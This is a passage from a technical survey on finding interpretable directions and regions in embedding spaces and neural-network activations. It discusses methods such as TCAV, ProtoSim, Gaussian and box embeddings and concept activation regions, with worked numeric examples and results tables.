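A direction's label is only a clue to its meaning. The "vhs" direction picks out older films, which first came out on formats like VHS. For wines, the method found directions for many flavours but none for tannins, acidity or heaviness, three of the most natural ways to compare wines. However, a direction labelled "dark fruits" was closely correlated with tannins.

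The same directions can describe how two objects differ. Derrac and Schockaert subtracted one object's point from the other's and looked for the words whose directions were closest to the result. A cupcake shop differs from a hobby shop in *icing* and *dessert*, but from a bagel shop in *gift* and *handmade*. The results were worse for similar wines. The top terms for how chardonnay differs from pinot blanc included *my husband*. The researchers suggest that 330 wines are too few to determine a space of 100 dimensions.

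The classifier learns only whether a word is present, but its direction is used to rank objects by degree. This assumes that films farther from the boundary are more violent, even though a single use of *violent* counts as much as a hundred. Derrac and Schockaert also tried judging directions by how well their rankings matched word counts, but the early results were less promising.

### Why the directions need not be orthogonal

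Derrac and Schockaert choose 200 directions, which cannot all be at right angles to one another because a space with 100 dimensions has room for at most 100 such directions. Properties such as "scary" and "violent" also overlap, so we would not expect their directions to be at right angles.

Suppose the direction for "scary" is (1, 0) and the direction for "violent" is (0.8, 0.6). A film at (5, 0) scores 5 for scariness and 4 for violence. If we forced the second direction to a right angle with the first, it would become (0, 1), and the film would score 0 for violence. The new direction would measure only how much more violent a film is than its scariness suggests. But if we keep the original angle, moving a film along one direction also changes its score on the other.

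### Features that apply only to some objects

Some features apply only to some objects. "Faithful to the book" is useful for comparing film adaptations but is meaningless for other films. Alshaikh, Bouraoui and Schockaert (2020), in *Hierarchical Linear Disentanglement of Data-Driven Conceptual Spaces*, found a similar case in a space of organisations. A flat boundary separated political organisations from the rest fairly well, but no single flat boundary did the same for left-wing organisations.

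They therefore applied the 2015 method twice. The first round finds primary features, such as "political". The second looks for sub-features of each primary feature, using only the objects that have it. In the film space, "gore" split into zombie films, serial-killer films and other groups, while "delightful, cute" split into romances, musicals, children's films and several more. Gärdenfors's domains suggest sorting the features themselves into groups, or facets, instead. Alshaikh and colleagues had tried this in 2019 and found it feasible only when they also used pre-trained word embeddings.

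One test of the sub-features measured how well a single feature could predict categories that people already use, such as film genres. Predictions were scored with F1, which combines the share of a category's members that the prediction finds with the share of its picks that are right. Randomly chosen directions served as a control.

| Category | Random directions | Primary features only | With sub-features |
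|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Country of an organisation | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Administrative location of a building | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The primary features did no better than random directions for film genres. Among hundreds or thousands of random directions, some will line up with a genre by chance, so a few well-matched examples are weak evidence that a method finds the important directions in a space.

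Alshaikh and colleagues also tried forcing each sub-feature to be perpendicular to its primary feature. This constraint usually made results slightly worse, but it gave the best method overall for types of place, where the data were noisy.

### Choosing the features in advance

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Marie Curie, was born in, Warsaw). Embedding models turn each person, place or other entity in the graph into a vector. One of them, TransE, adjusts the vectors until the vector for Marie Curie plus the vector for "was born in" is close to the vector for Warsaw. The axes of the resulting vector space have no readable meaning.

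*Towards Interpretable Embeddings*, by Jain, Domingues and colleagues, presents InterpretE, a method that builds a small, readable space from entity vectors whose axes mean nothing. The user chooses features, such as "born in Europe", and the method trains one SVM for each. An entity's signed distance from each SVM's boundary becomes one of its new coordinates, so five features give a vector of five numbers, each with a known label.

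Jain and colleagues tested the classifiers on entities left out of training, using five embedding models. On the YAGO3-10 graph, kappa was at least 0.99 for a person's gender and between 0.74 and 0.78 for six occupations. On the FB15K-237 graph, kappa was between 0.65 and 0.72 for five film genres.

The graph already contains the labels, so one could use ones and zeros as coordinates. Jain and colleagues object that this would lose the finer information in the original vectors. But it isn't clear what a larger value on "born in Europe" means, since a person either was born there or wasn't. The method also can't discover a feature that nobody thought of. The researchers asked a language model, Mistral-7B, to propose features, but its answers were inconsistent. One list included "is connected to an airport or location" alongside gender and citizenship.

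### Directions from seed words

Training a classifier takes many labelled examples. A common shortcut needs only a few seed words from each end of the scale. If H is the set of seeds with a high value and L the set with a low value, the direction is

v = (average vector of H) − (average vector of L),

and an object's score is the dot product of its vector with v. Applied to a network's activations, this is the difference-in-means method from the AxBench comparison.

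The result depends heavily on the seeds. The table shows three attempts to find sweetness in the four foods.

| Food | True sweetness | Honey − lemon: (7, −8) | Honey − cucumber: (7, −1) | Average of honey and banana − average of cucumber and lemon: (6, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey | 9 | 55 | 62 | 50 |
| Banana | 7 | 33 | 47 | 34 |
| Cucumber | 2 | −2 | 12 | 4 |
| Lemon | 2 | −58 | 5 | −24 |

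Cucumber and lemon are equally unsweet, but the first direction places them 56 apart, more than twice the gap between honey and banana. Honey and lemon also differ in sourness, and subtracting their vectors captures both differences. Honey and cucumber differ much less in sourness, so their direction places cucumber and lemon only 7 apart.

Averaging over more seeds helps only if the unwanted differences cancel out. In the last column they don't, because lemon makes the unsweet group much more sour. The best pair is banana and cucumber, which differ only in sweetness and give the direction (5, 0). But to choose that pair, we would already have to know how sour the foods are. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a direction based on banana as the only sweet food may measure yellowness instead of sweetness. A difference-in-means direction has the same weakness if, say, the texts that contain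 a concept are also longer than the others.

### Repairing the seeds with human ratings

In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) combined seed words with human ratings. For danger, the seed words were *safe*, *harmless* and *calm* at one end and *dangerous*, *deadly* and *threatening* at the other. The ratings came from a 2022 study by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, in which people rated animals, clothes, cities and other things on qualities such as danger, size and cost.

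Fitting a direction to the ratings alone, without seeds, barely worked. This method finds the direction on which each word's projection best matches its rating. With GloVe vectors, it put 54% of word pairs in the right order, compared with 49% for random scores. A GloVe vector has 300 entries and most categories had only 50 rated words, so many directions fit the ratings perfectly. When Erk and Apidianaki shuffled the ratings among the words, they still got a perfect fit every time.

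The successful version gives the seeds extreme made-up ratings, adds them to the rated words, and penalises fitted directions that differ from the seed direction. Compared with using seeds alone, this raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 64% to 80% for GloVe, from 64% to 71% for the language model BERT, and from 57% to 69% for the related model RoBERTa.

The ratings helped most where the seed directions were worst. The average gain was 27.3 percentage points for the fifth of cases with the worst seed directions and 1.7 for the fifth with the best. For example, accuracy rose from 46% to 83% on how expensive US states are, but stayed at 87% on the gender of first names. When 13 animals were ranked by size, the seed direction put the ant third, behind the whale and the mammoth. The repaired direction put it between the hamster and the crow, which is still too high.

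### A description as a direction

Language models make it possible to do without examples. In ProtoSim, Kumar and colleagues ask a model to embed the phrase "a very sweet food" and use the resulting vector as the direction. A banana's sweetness is then

emb("food item banana") · emb("a very sweet food").

This works badly with unmodified models because descriptions such as "a very sweet food" and names of particular foods lie in different parts of the space. Kumar and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model with two losses.

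The first loss moves descriptions closer to things that fit them. GPT-4o generated 123 target properties, such as "long river", each with seven examples and four wrong properties, such as "short river" and "small city". If c is the average vector of the examples, f₀ the right property and f₁ to f₄ the wrong ones, the loss is

L₁ = −ln [exp(emb(f₀)·c / T) / Σₖ exp(emb(fₖ)·c / T)],

where the sum runs over all five properties and T is a constant. Suppose the right property has a score of 2 after division by T, and the wrong ones have scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The loss is then 0.81. Raising the right property's score to 4 lowers it to 0.16.

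The second loss concerns order. For two objects e₁ and e₂ and a feature f, it is

L₂ = σ(−αy (e₁ − e₂)·emb(f)),

where y is 1 if e₁ should rank higher and −1 if e₂ should, α is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With α = 1, the loss is 0.12 if the right object scores higher by 2, and 0.88 if the wrong one does. Training minimises L₁ + λL₂, averaged over the training data, where λ sets the weight of the second loss.

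To test taste, Kumar and colleagues used the 590 foods scored by a trained panel. They trained on rankings of rocks, odours and music, but not taste. The table shows the percentage of food pairs that each method put in the same order as the panel, so guessing would give about 50%. The pairwise baseline is the same model, Llama3-8B, fine-tuned to answer questions such as which of two foods is sweeter.

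| Method | Sweet | Salty | Sour | Bitter | Umami | Fatty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoSim before fine-tuning | 55.6 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 47.1 | 62.1 | 48.2 | 53.5 |
| ProtoSim, both losses | 78.2 | 79.1 | 70.0 | 60.6 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Pairwise baseline | 79.7 | 71.5 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 68.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the first loss, which reaches 72.4% by itself. The second reaches 66.2% by itself, so learning to rank rocks, odours and music helps a model to rank tastes. ProtoSim also takes much less computation. Comparing every pair of 590 foods takes 173,755 questions for each quality, while ProtoSim needs one vector for each food and one for each quality.

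ProtoSim also scores how much of a property something has. Its sweetness scores correlated at 0.75 with the panel's, although it rated coffee with sugar much too sweet and cola not sweet enough. It did less well on factual quantities. It ordered only 58.4% of pairs correctly by mass, and GPT-4.1, when asked directly, was far better on facts such as river lengths and country populations.

The fine-tuning is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain an existing model, because it changes the space, and a direction that works afterwards may not have worked in the original. Kumar and colleagues also tried aligning descriptions and foods with a linear map, which would have left the model unchanged, but their early results weren't competitive.

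### Concept activation vectors

In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues used directions to study what affects a network's output. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), begins much like Derrac and Schockaert's. To study stripes in an image network, a researcher collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, v.

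The next step measures how the output changes along v. Let a be the activation for a picture of a zebra, and let h(a) be the score that the rest of the network computes for "zebra". The sensitivity is

S = ∇h(a) · v,

the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves in the direction of stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Since any direction gives some score, the researcher repeats the procedure with many random sets and keeps the concept only if its scores differ clearly from those of random directions.

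We can apply TCAV to the dessert network from the first section, which accepts or rejects foods based on the score (sweetness − sourness)/√2. The sensitivity is 0.71 for every food along the sweetness direction (1, 0), and −0.71 along the sourness direction (0, 1). TCAV shows that sourness lowers a food's score, which the sweetness probe did not show.

But the test can mislead if the direction doesn't match the concept. If the analyst labels the honey-minus-lemon direction "sweet" and scales it to length 1, its sensitivity is 1.00. This is higher than the sensitivity for true sweetness because the direction also includes the absence of sourness, so the analyst would overestimate how much sweetness matters. The sensitivity also covers only small changes around each input, so it doesn't show how far the network relies on the concept.

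### The linear representation hypothesis

All these methods assume that the feature they look for is a direction. The linear representation hypothesis makes this a general claim about neural networks. As Barez and colleagues define it, a concept is linearly represented if there is a direction φ such that the projection of an activation onto φ approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding φ to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The strong version holds that all concepts are best represented like this, so that any activation h is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

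h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The weak version holds only that some concepts are.

There is good evidence for the weak version. Alshaikh and colleagues describe earlier work that found directions in word embeddings that rank countries by life expectancy and GDP. In language models, linear probes can detect many concepts, and adding a single direction can change the output predictably. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to find many directions that people can interpret and use for steering.

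This evidence varies in strength. A probe has to work on new examples, because success on its training examples means little. Erk and Apidianaki got perfect fits even to shuffled ratings. Sparse autoencoders can only return directions, even if the features take some other form. Steering is more convincing because it tests whether a direction affects the output. But Barez and colleagues point out that even a direction that reliably makes a model refuse requests may be only one of several structures that represent refusal.

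The strong version of the hypothesis is doubtful because some features have a curved geometry and some computations depend on nonlinear interactions between features. A simpler problem is that a direction can work within one group of objects but fail across the whole space, as with the left-wing organisations. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

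### Structure that comes and goes between layers

In a language model, the search also depends on the layer. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) studied colour, pitch, emotion and taste in four open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. They gave the models short prompts, such as "The description of color given as #9B081A", and recorded the last token's activation at each layer.

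They then compared the distances between activations with human data on how similar the colours, tones, tastes and emotions are. They computed the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. They also made a two-dimensional map from each set, rotated one map to fit the other as closely as possible, and measured the remaining mismatch.

The match with human judgements was usually weak in the early layers, strongest at an intermediate layer, and weaker again towards the end. At its best layer, Llama-3-8B arranged colours in a circle much like the human colour wheel. The match for taste peaked early and faded quickly, and individual distances between tastes matched human judgements less well than distances in the other domains. The match for emotion was the most stable, and emotions remained fairly well organised in the later layers. In Qwen-3-4B, the match for colour faded, recovered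 in the deeper layers and faded again.

Singh and Chopra don't explain why the structure appears or fades. Their measures also can't identify a direction for sweetness, since both give the same result however the space is rotated. But their findings are a reason to search every layer, since someone who looks only at the last one could miss an arrangement of tastes that was clear much earlier in the network.

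## How can a concept be represented as a region?

Directions suit qualities that come in degrees, such as sweetness. But terms like *dog* and *train station* name categories, and an ordinary embedding represents each of them as a single point. The points for *animal* and *poodle* don't show that *animal* covers far more things. The distance between two points doesn't show which category includes the other, because *dog* is as far from *animal* as *animal* is from *dog*. A point also has no edge, so it can't show which cases are borderline. *Learning Conceptual Space Representations of Interrelated Concepts* (Bouraoui and Schockaert, 2018) gives the example of teal, which is a borderline case of both blue and green but may be a very good example of a cool colour.

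A region has a size and a boundary, and it can lie inside another region. The boundary is difficult to find because an embedding provides only points.

### Regions around a word's uses

*Inferences on regions in semantic space* (Erk, 2009) proposed representing words as regions to support inferences such as "a horse ran, so an animal moved". The inference holds if the region for *horse* lies inside the region for *animal* and the region for *run* lies inside the region for *move*.

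A companion paper, *Representing words as regions in vector space* (2009), tested two ways to find the boundaries. A verb's usual vector summarizes all its uses. Erk also built a vector for each use by averaging the verb's vector with that of its direct object, so "supersede knowledge" and "supersede collection" became different points. The region for *supersede* should contain the points for its own uses and exclude those for other verbs. Nobody has to label the examples, because the verb in each one is already in the text.

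The centred model puts a region around the verb's usual vector w. For a use x, let dᵢ = (wᵢ − xᵢ)² be the squared difference on dimension i. Then

P(x is in the region) = exp(Σ βᵢdᵢ) / [exp(Σ βᵢdᵢ) + exp(Σ γᵢdᵢ)],

where β and γ are learned weights for "in" and "out". If βᵢ is strongly negative, membership drops quickly with distance on dimension i. If it is close to zero, uses can vary freely there. The nearest-neighbour model instead stores known uses and assigns a new one to the majority among the five closest, so its regions can have several separate pieces.

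Erk tested both on verb–object pairs that did not occur in the training texts. Precision is the share of accepted uses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct uses that the region accepts.

| Test | Centred: precision, recall | Nearest-neighbour: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 120 verbs with one sense | 99.6%, 91.3% | 71.1%, 99.9% |
| 430 verbs, 6.8 senses on average | 100%, 92.9% | 99.6%, 99.8% |
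| Uses of narrower verbs | 95.2%, 43.4% | 68.3%, 58.6% |

The single centred region's recall rose from 86% for verbs with one sense to 99.5% for verbs with more than 20, although one might expect such a region to fail for verbs with many senses. Erk suggests that the boundary was too tight for verbs whose uses are all alike. The scores probably overstate how well both models work, because half of every point for *supersede* comes from the vector for *supersede* itself.

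The last row of the table concerns inclusion. Erk trained the region for *follow* on its own uses and on those of narrower verbs such as *supersede* and *guard*, then tested it on new uses of the narrower verbs. The centred region missed more than half of them. The inclusions came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, so the experiment shows that regions can store such knowledge but doesn't show that they can be used to extract it from text.

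### Words as Gaussians

*Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding* (Vilnis and McCallum, 2014) represents each word as a 50-dimensional Gaussian, with a mean and a variance in each dimension. The means give the word's position and the variances its breadth. The Gaussian's contours are ellipsoids, so it acts as a region with soft edges. Training on about 3 billion words of text makes each word's Gaussian overlap more with those of words that appear near it in the text than with those of random words. Words that occur in varied contexts tend to get wide Gaussians. Among the neighbours of *food*, for example, *drink* and *meal* had large variances, and *gluten* and *stevia* had small ones.

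To measure inclusion, Vilnis and McCallum used the KL divergence, which differs depending on which Gaussian comes first. If P has mean m and standard deviation p on a dimension, and Q has mean n and standard deviation q, then

KL(P‖Q) = ½ Σ [p²/q² + (m − n)²/q² − 1 − ln(p²/q²)],

where the sum runs over the dimensions. A low value means that most of P lies where Q is also reasonably dense.

Suppose that on a single dimension *animal* has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, *dog* has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and *cat* has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. The divergence of *dog* from *animal* is 1.04, while the divergence of *animal* from *dog* is 8.11. The divergence between *dog* and *cat* is 8.00 in both directions. These values fit the facts that dogs are animals, that animals in general aren't dogs, and that neither *dog* nor *cat* includes the other.

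The divergence also increases with differences in breadth, so it isn't a pure test of inclusion. If *poodle* has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, its divergence from *animal* is 2.62, higher than that of *dog*, although a poodle is no less an animal.

On a test of whether one word in a pair implies the other, KL divergence reached an average precision of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the cosine similarity of the means. (Average precision is high if the true pairs rank above the false ones.) The best F1 scores were closer, at 79.0% for KL divergence and 77.0% for cosine similarity, even though cosine similarity is symmetric and so can't distinguish "dogs are animals" from "animals are dogs".

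Learning the variances during training was essential. Vilnis and McCallum also tried taking ordinary word vectors and computing each word's variance from the vectors of the words around it. With these variances, KL divergence scored 70%, below the 76% for cosine similarity. The variances were so small that hardly any Gaussian could fit inside another, and enlarging all of them blurred the differences between words.

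Text also leaves many inclusions unstated. People write "look at that dog" and "look at that bird", but rarely "look at that mammal". *Hierarchical Density Order Embeddings* (2018) notes that some narrower words are only weakly enclosed by the broader ones. When Vilnis and McCallum trained Gaussians directly on two small hierarchies, the Gaussians captured every inclusion, but categories with the same parent overlapped because little in the training pushed them apart.

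*Rock* has several senses, so a single Gaussian for it has to cover stones, music and everything between them. *Multimodal Word Distributions* (2017) found that single Gaussians become too wide for such words. Giving each word several Gaussians raised both entailment scores by about two points.

### Ellipsoids from rankings

Vilnis and McCallum's ellipsoids can stretch only along the axes. Jameel and Schockaert (2017), in *Modeling Context Words as Regions*, wanted ellipsoids that could also tilt. For each word, they ranked the other words by how much more often than chance they occur near it. They then trained the vectors and boundaries together, so that each boundary encloses the words at one level of the ranking and excludes those at the next level down. This produces a series of nested ellipsoids around each word.

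The method uses a quadratic kernel, which adds the squares and products of coordinates as extra coordinates. A flat boundary in the larger space can then be curved in the original one. If s is sweetness and r is sourness, for instance, the foods within a distance of 3 from banana (7, 2) are those with

s² + r² − 14s − 4r + 44 ≤ 0.

This boundary is a circle in s and r, but it is flat in s², r², s and r. Honey has a value of −4 and lies inside the circle, while cucumber has a value of 16 and lies outside. Adding the product sr as another term allows the boundary to be a tilted ellipse.

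Jameel and Schockaert fitted a Gaussian to the words inside each outermost ellipsoid and tested the Gaussians on five sets of word pairs, including the one from the earlier study. On that set, KL divergence had an average precision of 0.871, cosine similarity between their word vectors had 0.873, and cosine similarity between vectors from Skip-gram, a standard embedding method, had 0.682. Cosine similarity between their vectors also beat KL divergence on the other four sets. Multiplying the divergence by one minus the cosine worked best, with 0.878, but across the five sets it improved on cosine similarity alone by at most 0.007. Most of the improvement over Skip-gram therefore came from better vectors, and the regions added a little information about which word is broader.

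They also used *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset in which people rated inclusion by degree, so a cat can count as a more typical animal than an amoeba. The combined measure had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with these ratings, compared with 0.16 for Skip-gram. For verbs, Skip-gram did better, with 0.30 against 0.20.

### Concepts with few known instances

The vector for a category's name can be a poor guide to where the vectors of its members are. Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, found that vectors for named entities fit a category much better when the category is represented by the average vector of its known instances than by the vector of its common noun. A region for *conference* should therefore start from the vectors of particular conferences, not from the vector of the word.

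Many concepts have only a handful of known instances, in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Five points in a 300-dimensional space lie in a flat subspace with at most four dimensions. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix fitted to them has no width in at least 296 directions, so it excludes almost every new instance.

Bouraoui and Schockaert reduced the problem by estimating a separate mean and variance for each dimension, then added background knowledge. Suppose we expect a concept's mean on one dimension to be m₀, with variance p², before looking at any instances. After n instances x₁, …, xₙ, which themselves vary around the mean with variance s², the best estimate is

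(m₀/p² + Σxᵢ/s²) / (1/p² + n/s²).

If we expect a kind of dessert to have a sweetness of 6, with p² = 1 and s² = 4, a single instance with a sweetness of 9 raises the estimate to 6.6. Twenty instances that average 9 raise it to 8.5. The expectation therefore matters most when there are few instances.

The expectations came from SUMO, an ontology (a set of logical rules about how concepts are related), and from the vectors of the concepts' names. In SUMO, every train station is a terminal building or a transit building, so the mean for *train station* should be a plausible position for such a building. If the means of related concepts all differ from the vectors of their names by about the same shift, applying that shift to the vector for *train station* gives another estimate of its mean. For the variances, the method used similar concepts and the broader concept, which should be at least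 as wide. Because the estimates for the concepts depend on one another, the algorithm re-estimated them in turn many times and averaged the results.

The test was to decide whether an individual belongs to a concept. The table shows F1 scores for this method and for two SVMs, one with flat boundaries and one with quadratic boundaries.

| Known instances | Flat SVM | Quadratic SVM | Gaussians with background knowledge |
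|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 6–10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 11–50 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| More than 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

For concepts with 11 to 50 known instances, Gaussians scored 0.28 without background knowledge, 0.30 with only the name vectors, 0.33 with only the ontology, and 0.38 with both. The regions were still unreliable. For concepts with five or fewer known instances, about three in four of the individuals classified as members were not members, although the task was hard because non-members outnumbered members by more than ten to one.

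Ellipsoids around a few instances also leave most of the space outside any concept. Gärdenfors had suggested giving each concept a central point, or prototype, and assigning every object to the nearest one. The regions are then convex and leave no gaps, but the method needs a complete set of rival concepts, such as all the common colour names. *Modelling Semantic Categories using Conceptual Neighborhood* (2019) relaxed this requirement by looking for a concept's closest rivals. As Bouraoui and colleagues describe it, the method fits one Gaussian to the concept and its rivals together, then divides it with logistic regression. An unusual songbook may lie far from all known songbooks but still fall on the correct side of the boundaries that separate songbooks from brochures and guidebooks.

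To find rivals, the researchers trained a text classifier on sentences that mention two concepts together, such as a sentence about a hamlet being smaller than a village. On average, the resulting regions were much better than Gaussians fitted to the known instances alone, but their quality depended on having good rivals. For the ketch, a type of sailing boat, the classifier chose the cutter, another type, and F1 was 74%. For the heavy bomber, it chose the triplane, and F1 was 41%.

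### Boxes

A box is an even simpler shape, with a lower and an upper limit on each dimension. Order embeddings, which *Improved Representation Learning for Predicting Commonsense Ontologies* (2017) uses, have only the lower limits. A concept x is a subcategory of y if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ on every dimension i. If *animal* is at (1, 1), *dog* at (3, 2) and *cat* at (2, 4), then dogs and cats are both animals. But the point (3, 4) counts as both a dog and a cat. Without upper limits, any two concepts overlap in this way, so order embeddings, unlike boxes, can't represent the fact that no dog is a cat.

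The table gives boxes for four concepts in two dimensions.

| Concept | Horizontal limits | Vertical limits | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0 to 10 | 0 to 8 | 80 |
| Dog | 1 to 4 | 2 to 6 | 12 |
| Cat | 5 to 8 | 2 to 6 | 12 |
| Pet | 2 to 7 | 1 to 5 | 20 |

The probability that something is an A, given that it is a B, is

P(A | B) = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(B),

where A ∩ B is the overlap and volume means area in two dimensions. The whole dog box lies inside the animal box, so P(animal | dog) = 12/12 = 1, while P(dog | animal) = 12/80 = 0.15. A smaller box for *poodle* inside the dog box would also give exactly 1 for *animal*, whereas KL divergence would penalise its narrowness.

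The dog and cat boxes don't overlap, so the concepts are disjoint and P(cat | dog) = 0. The *dog* and *pet* boxes overlap from 2 to 4 horizontally and from 2 to 5 vertically. This overlap is a box of area 6 that represents *pet dog*. Dividing its area by the dog box's area gives P(pet | dog) = 6/12 = 0.5, and dividing by the pet box's area gives P(dog | pet) = 6/20 = 0.3. These probabilities match real frequencies only if training has adjusted the boxes' areas to fit those frequencies.

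"Dog or cat" is harder to represent, because two separate boxes don't form a single box. The smallest box around both has an area of 28, including a strip of area 4 that belongs to neither. The region for "animal but not pet" isn't a box either.

Hard edges also complicate training. If *dog* and *animal* start out as separate boxes, moving one slightly leaves their overlap at zero, so training can't use the volume formula to determine which way to move it. It therefore needs a softened version of the formula or an additional term.

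Boxes also have the rotation problem from the four foods example. Rotating the points by 45 degrees turns the dog box into a tilted rectangle, and the smallest upright box around it has an area of 24.5, about twice the original. Gaussians with a separate variance for each dimension have the same weakness. The problem matters more when an analyst fits boxes to a finished embedding than when the method learns the points and regions together, because training can then adjust the points to suit the axes.

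### Rules and plausible conclusions

If regions are accurate, some logical reasoning can be done with geometry. Besides simple inclusions, regions can represent rules with several conditions. Such a rule holds if the overlap of the conditions' regions lies inside the conclusion's region. For example, "Every pet dog has a licence" holds if the 2-by-3 box for *pet dog* lies inside the region for *licensed*.

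Rules about relations need a space with more dimensions. Bouraoui and colleagues concatenate the vectors of two objects, so each pair is a point and each relation is a region. In their example, each animal has a single coordinate, so (lion, zebra) is a point in a plane and *eats* is a region of it. The rule that whatever eats an animal is a carnivore holds if every point in *eats* whose second coordinate lies in *animal* has its first coordinate in *carnivore*.

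Convex regions can't represent some sets of facts. Suppose a dog has coordinate 0 and a cat has coordinate 1. The region for *same species* has to contain (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the region for *different species* has to contain (0, 1) and (1, 0). If both regions are convex, they both contain the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), so they can't be disjoint. Many useful rules avoid this problem. Bouraoui and colleagues cite a proof that convex regions can represent any set of rules that has a finite model and in which each condition shares at most one variable with the conditions before it.

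Regions can also suggest rules that an ontology lacks. Suppose an ontology has rules that strawberries and oranges are healthy, but no such rule for raspberries. The similarity of raspberries to strawberries is some evidence that they are healthy too, but it is unclear how much similarity is enough. If raspberries lie between strawberries and oranges in the space, and the region for *healthy* is convex, it must include raspberries. In Derrac and Schockaert's spaces, geometric betweenness closely matched conceptual betweenness, which offers some support for this approach.

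The conclusion depends on the assumption that the concept's region is convex. The same argument would fail for the category "strawberry or orange", which includes both fruits but not raspberries. Bouraoui and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that concepts with a name in everyday language are natural enough for such inferences.

### Regions in a network's activations

The embeddings above represent words or objects, but one can also look for regions in the activations of a trained network. A concept activation vector requires a flat boundary between examples with and without a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that there is no reason to expect a network's activations to have one. Suppose a network that identifies four animals has activations near (1, 1) for tigers, (−1, −1) for zebras, (1, −1) for lions and (−1, 1) for cows. A flat boundary can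 separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can tell them apart. But no flat boundary separates the striped animals from the others, because (0, 0) is halfway between tigers and zebras and also halfway between lions and cows, so it would have to be on both sides.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compare how densely the two kinds of examples surround an activation h. If κ measures the closeness of two activations, the concept density is

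ρ(h) = (average κ between h and examples with the concept) − (average κ between h and examples without it).

Let κ be exp(−distance²), and take one example of each animal. An activation at (0.8, 0.9), near the tiger, has density ρ = 0.44, and one at (0.8, −0.9), near the lion, has ρ = −0.44. Defining the concept's region as wherever ρ is positive would require comparing each activation with every example. The researchers therefore train an SVM with a radial kernel, which depends only on distances. The SVM usually needs to keep only some of the examples.

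In this example, the region for stripes has two separate pieces, one around tigers and one around zebras, so it isn't convex. Regions can represent such shapes, which is their main advantage over a single direction. However, a researcher no longer has one vector to add to an activation to make it "more striped".

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of birds. Using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it, they found that the regions identified concepts in new examples substantially more accurately than flat boundaries did, especially in deeper layers. They also defined a TCAR score, the share of a class's examples whose activations lie in the concept's region. The table shows how well this score and the older TCAV score correlated with the share of examples that people labeled as having the concept.

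| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV, for instance, associated yellow wings with American crows. But comparing the methods against human labels favours TCAR, because the labels describe how common a concept is in the pictures, whereas TCAV measures how the concept affects the network's output.

In a medical example, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on data from 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Doctors grade these cancers from 1 to 5. The grade was not an input, but classifiers for the five grades identified them from the network's activations with 90% to 100% accuracy. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had learned the grading system. However, doctors compute the grade from two scores that were among the inputs, so the activations may just have preserved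 those scores. The classifiers also used flat boundaries, so the example doesn't show an advantage of curved regions.

A more flexible boundary also makes it easier to find a concept that the network doesn't use. For the dessert network from the first section, a region for "sweet" fitted to the four foods gives a TCAR score of 1. Like the sweetness probe, the score can't distinguish this network from one that relies on sweetness alone, because its calculation doesn't use anything after the layer with the region.

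## Are concepts convex regions in trained networks?

Most methods for fitting regions to concepts assume that the regions are convex, as boxes and ellipsoids are. Convexity also matters for inference. If strawberries and oranges are healthy, we can conclude that raspberries are too only if the region for *healthy* is convex. But in Crabbé and van der Schaar's example network, the region for stripes had two separate pieces. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about whether human concepts are convex since Gärdenfors proposed the idea in 1990. More recently, researchers have begun to measure convexity in trained networks.

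### Why concepts might be convex

The best-known argument starts from prototypes. People find some members of a category more typical than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than an eagle, and an eagle is more typical than a chicken. If people assign every object to the nearest prototype and measure distance in a straight line, every category is a convex region. An object x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q if

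‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖².

Expanding both sides and cancelling ‖x‖² leaves

2x·(q − p) < ‖q‖² − ‖p‖².

The left side is linear in x, so the points that satisfy the condition lie on one side of a flat boundary and form a half-space, which is convex. Each rival prototype gives one such half-space, and the category of p is the overlap of them all. This overlap is also convex, because the line segment between any two of its points stays inside every half-space.

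With honey (9, 1) and lemon (2, 9) as prototypes, an item belongs with honey if −14 × sweetness + 16 × sourness < 3. Banana gives −66, so it belongs with honey. Cucumber gives 4, so it narrowly belongs with lemon, which is 7.00 away, while honey is 7.07 away.

Balkenius and Gärdenfors give two more reasons in *Spaces in the Brain* (2016): convex categories are easier to learn and make communication more effective. A child who hears two shades called "red" can assume that the shades between them are red too, so a few examples cover a large region. In 2007, the linguist Gerhard Jäger modelled language as a game in which a sender sees a colour and picks one of a few words, and a receiver guesses the colour. The closer the guess, the more both players gain. In the long run, the words divide the space into nearest-prototype regions, although neither player started with any prototypes.

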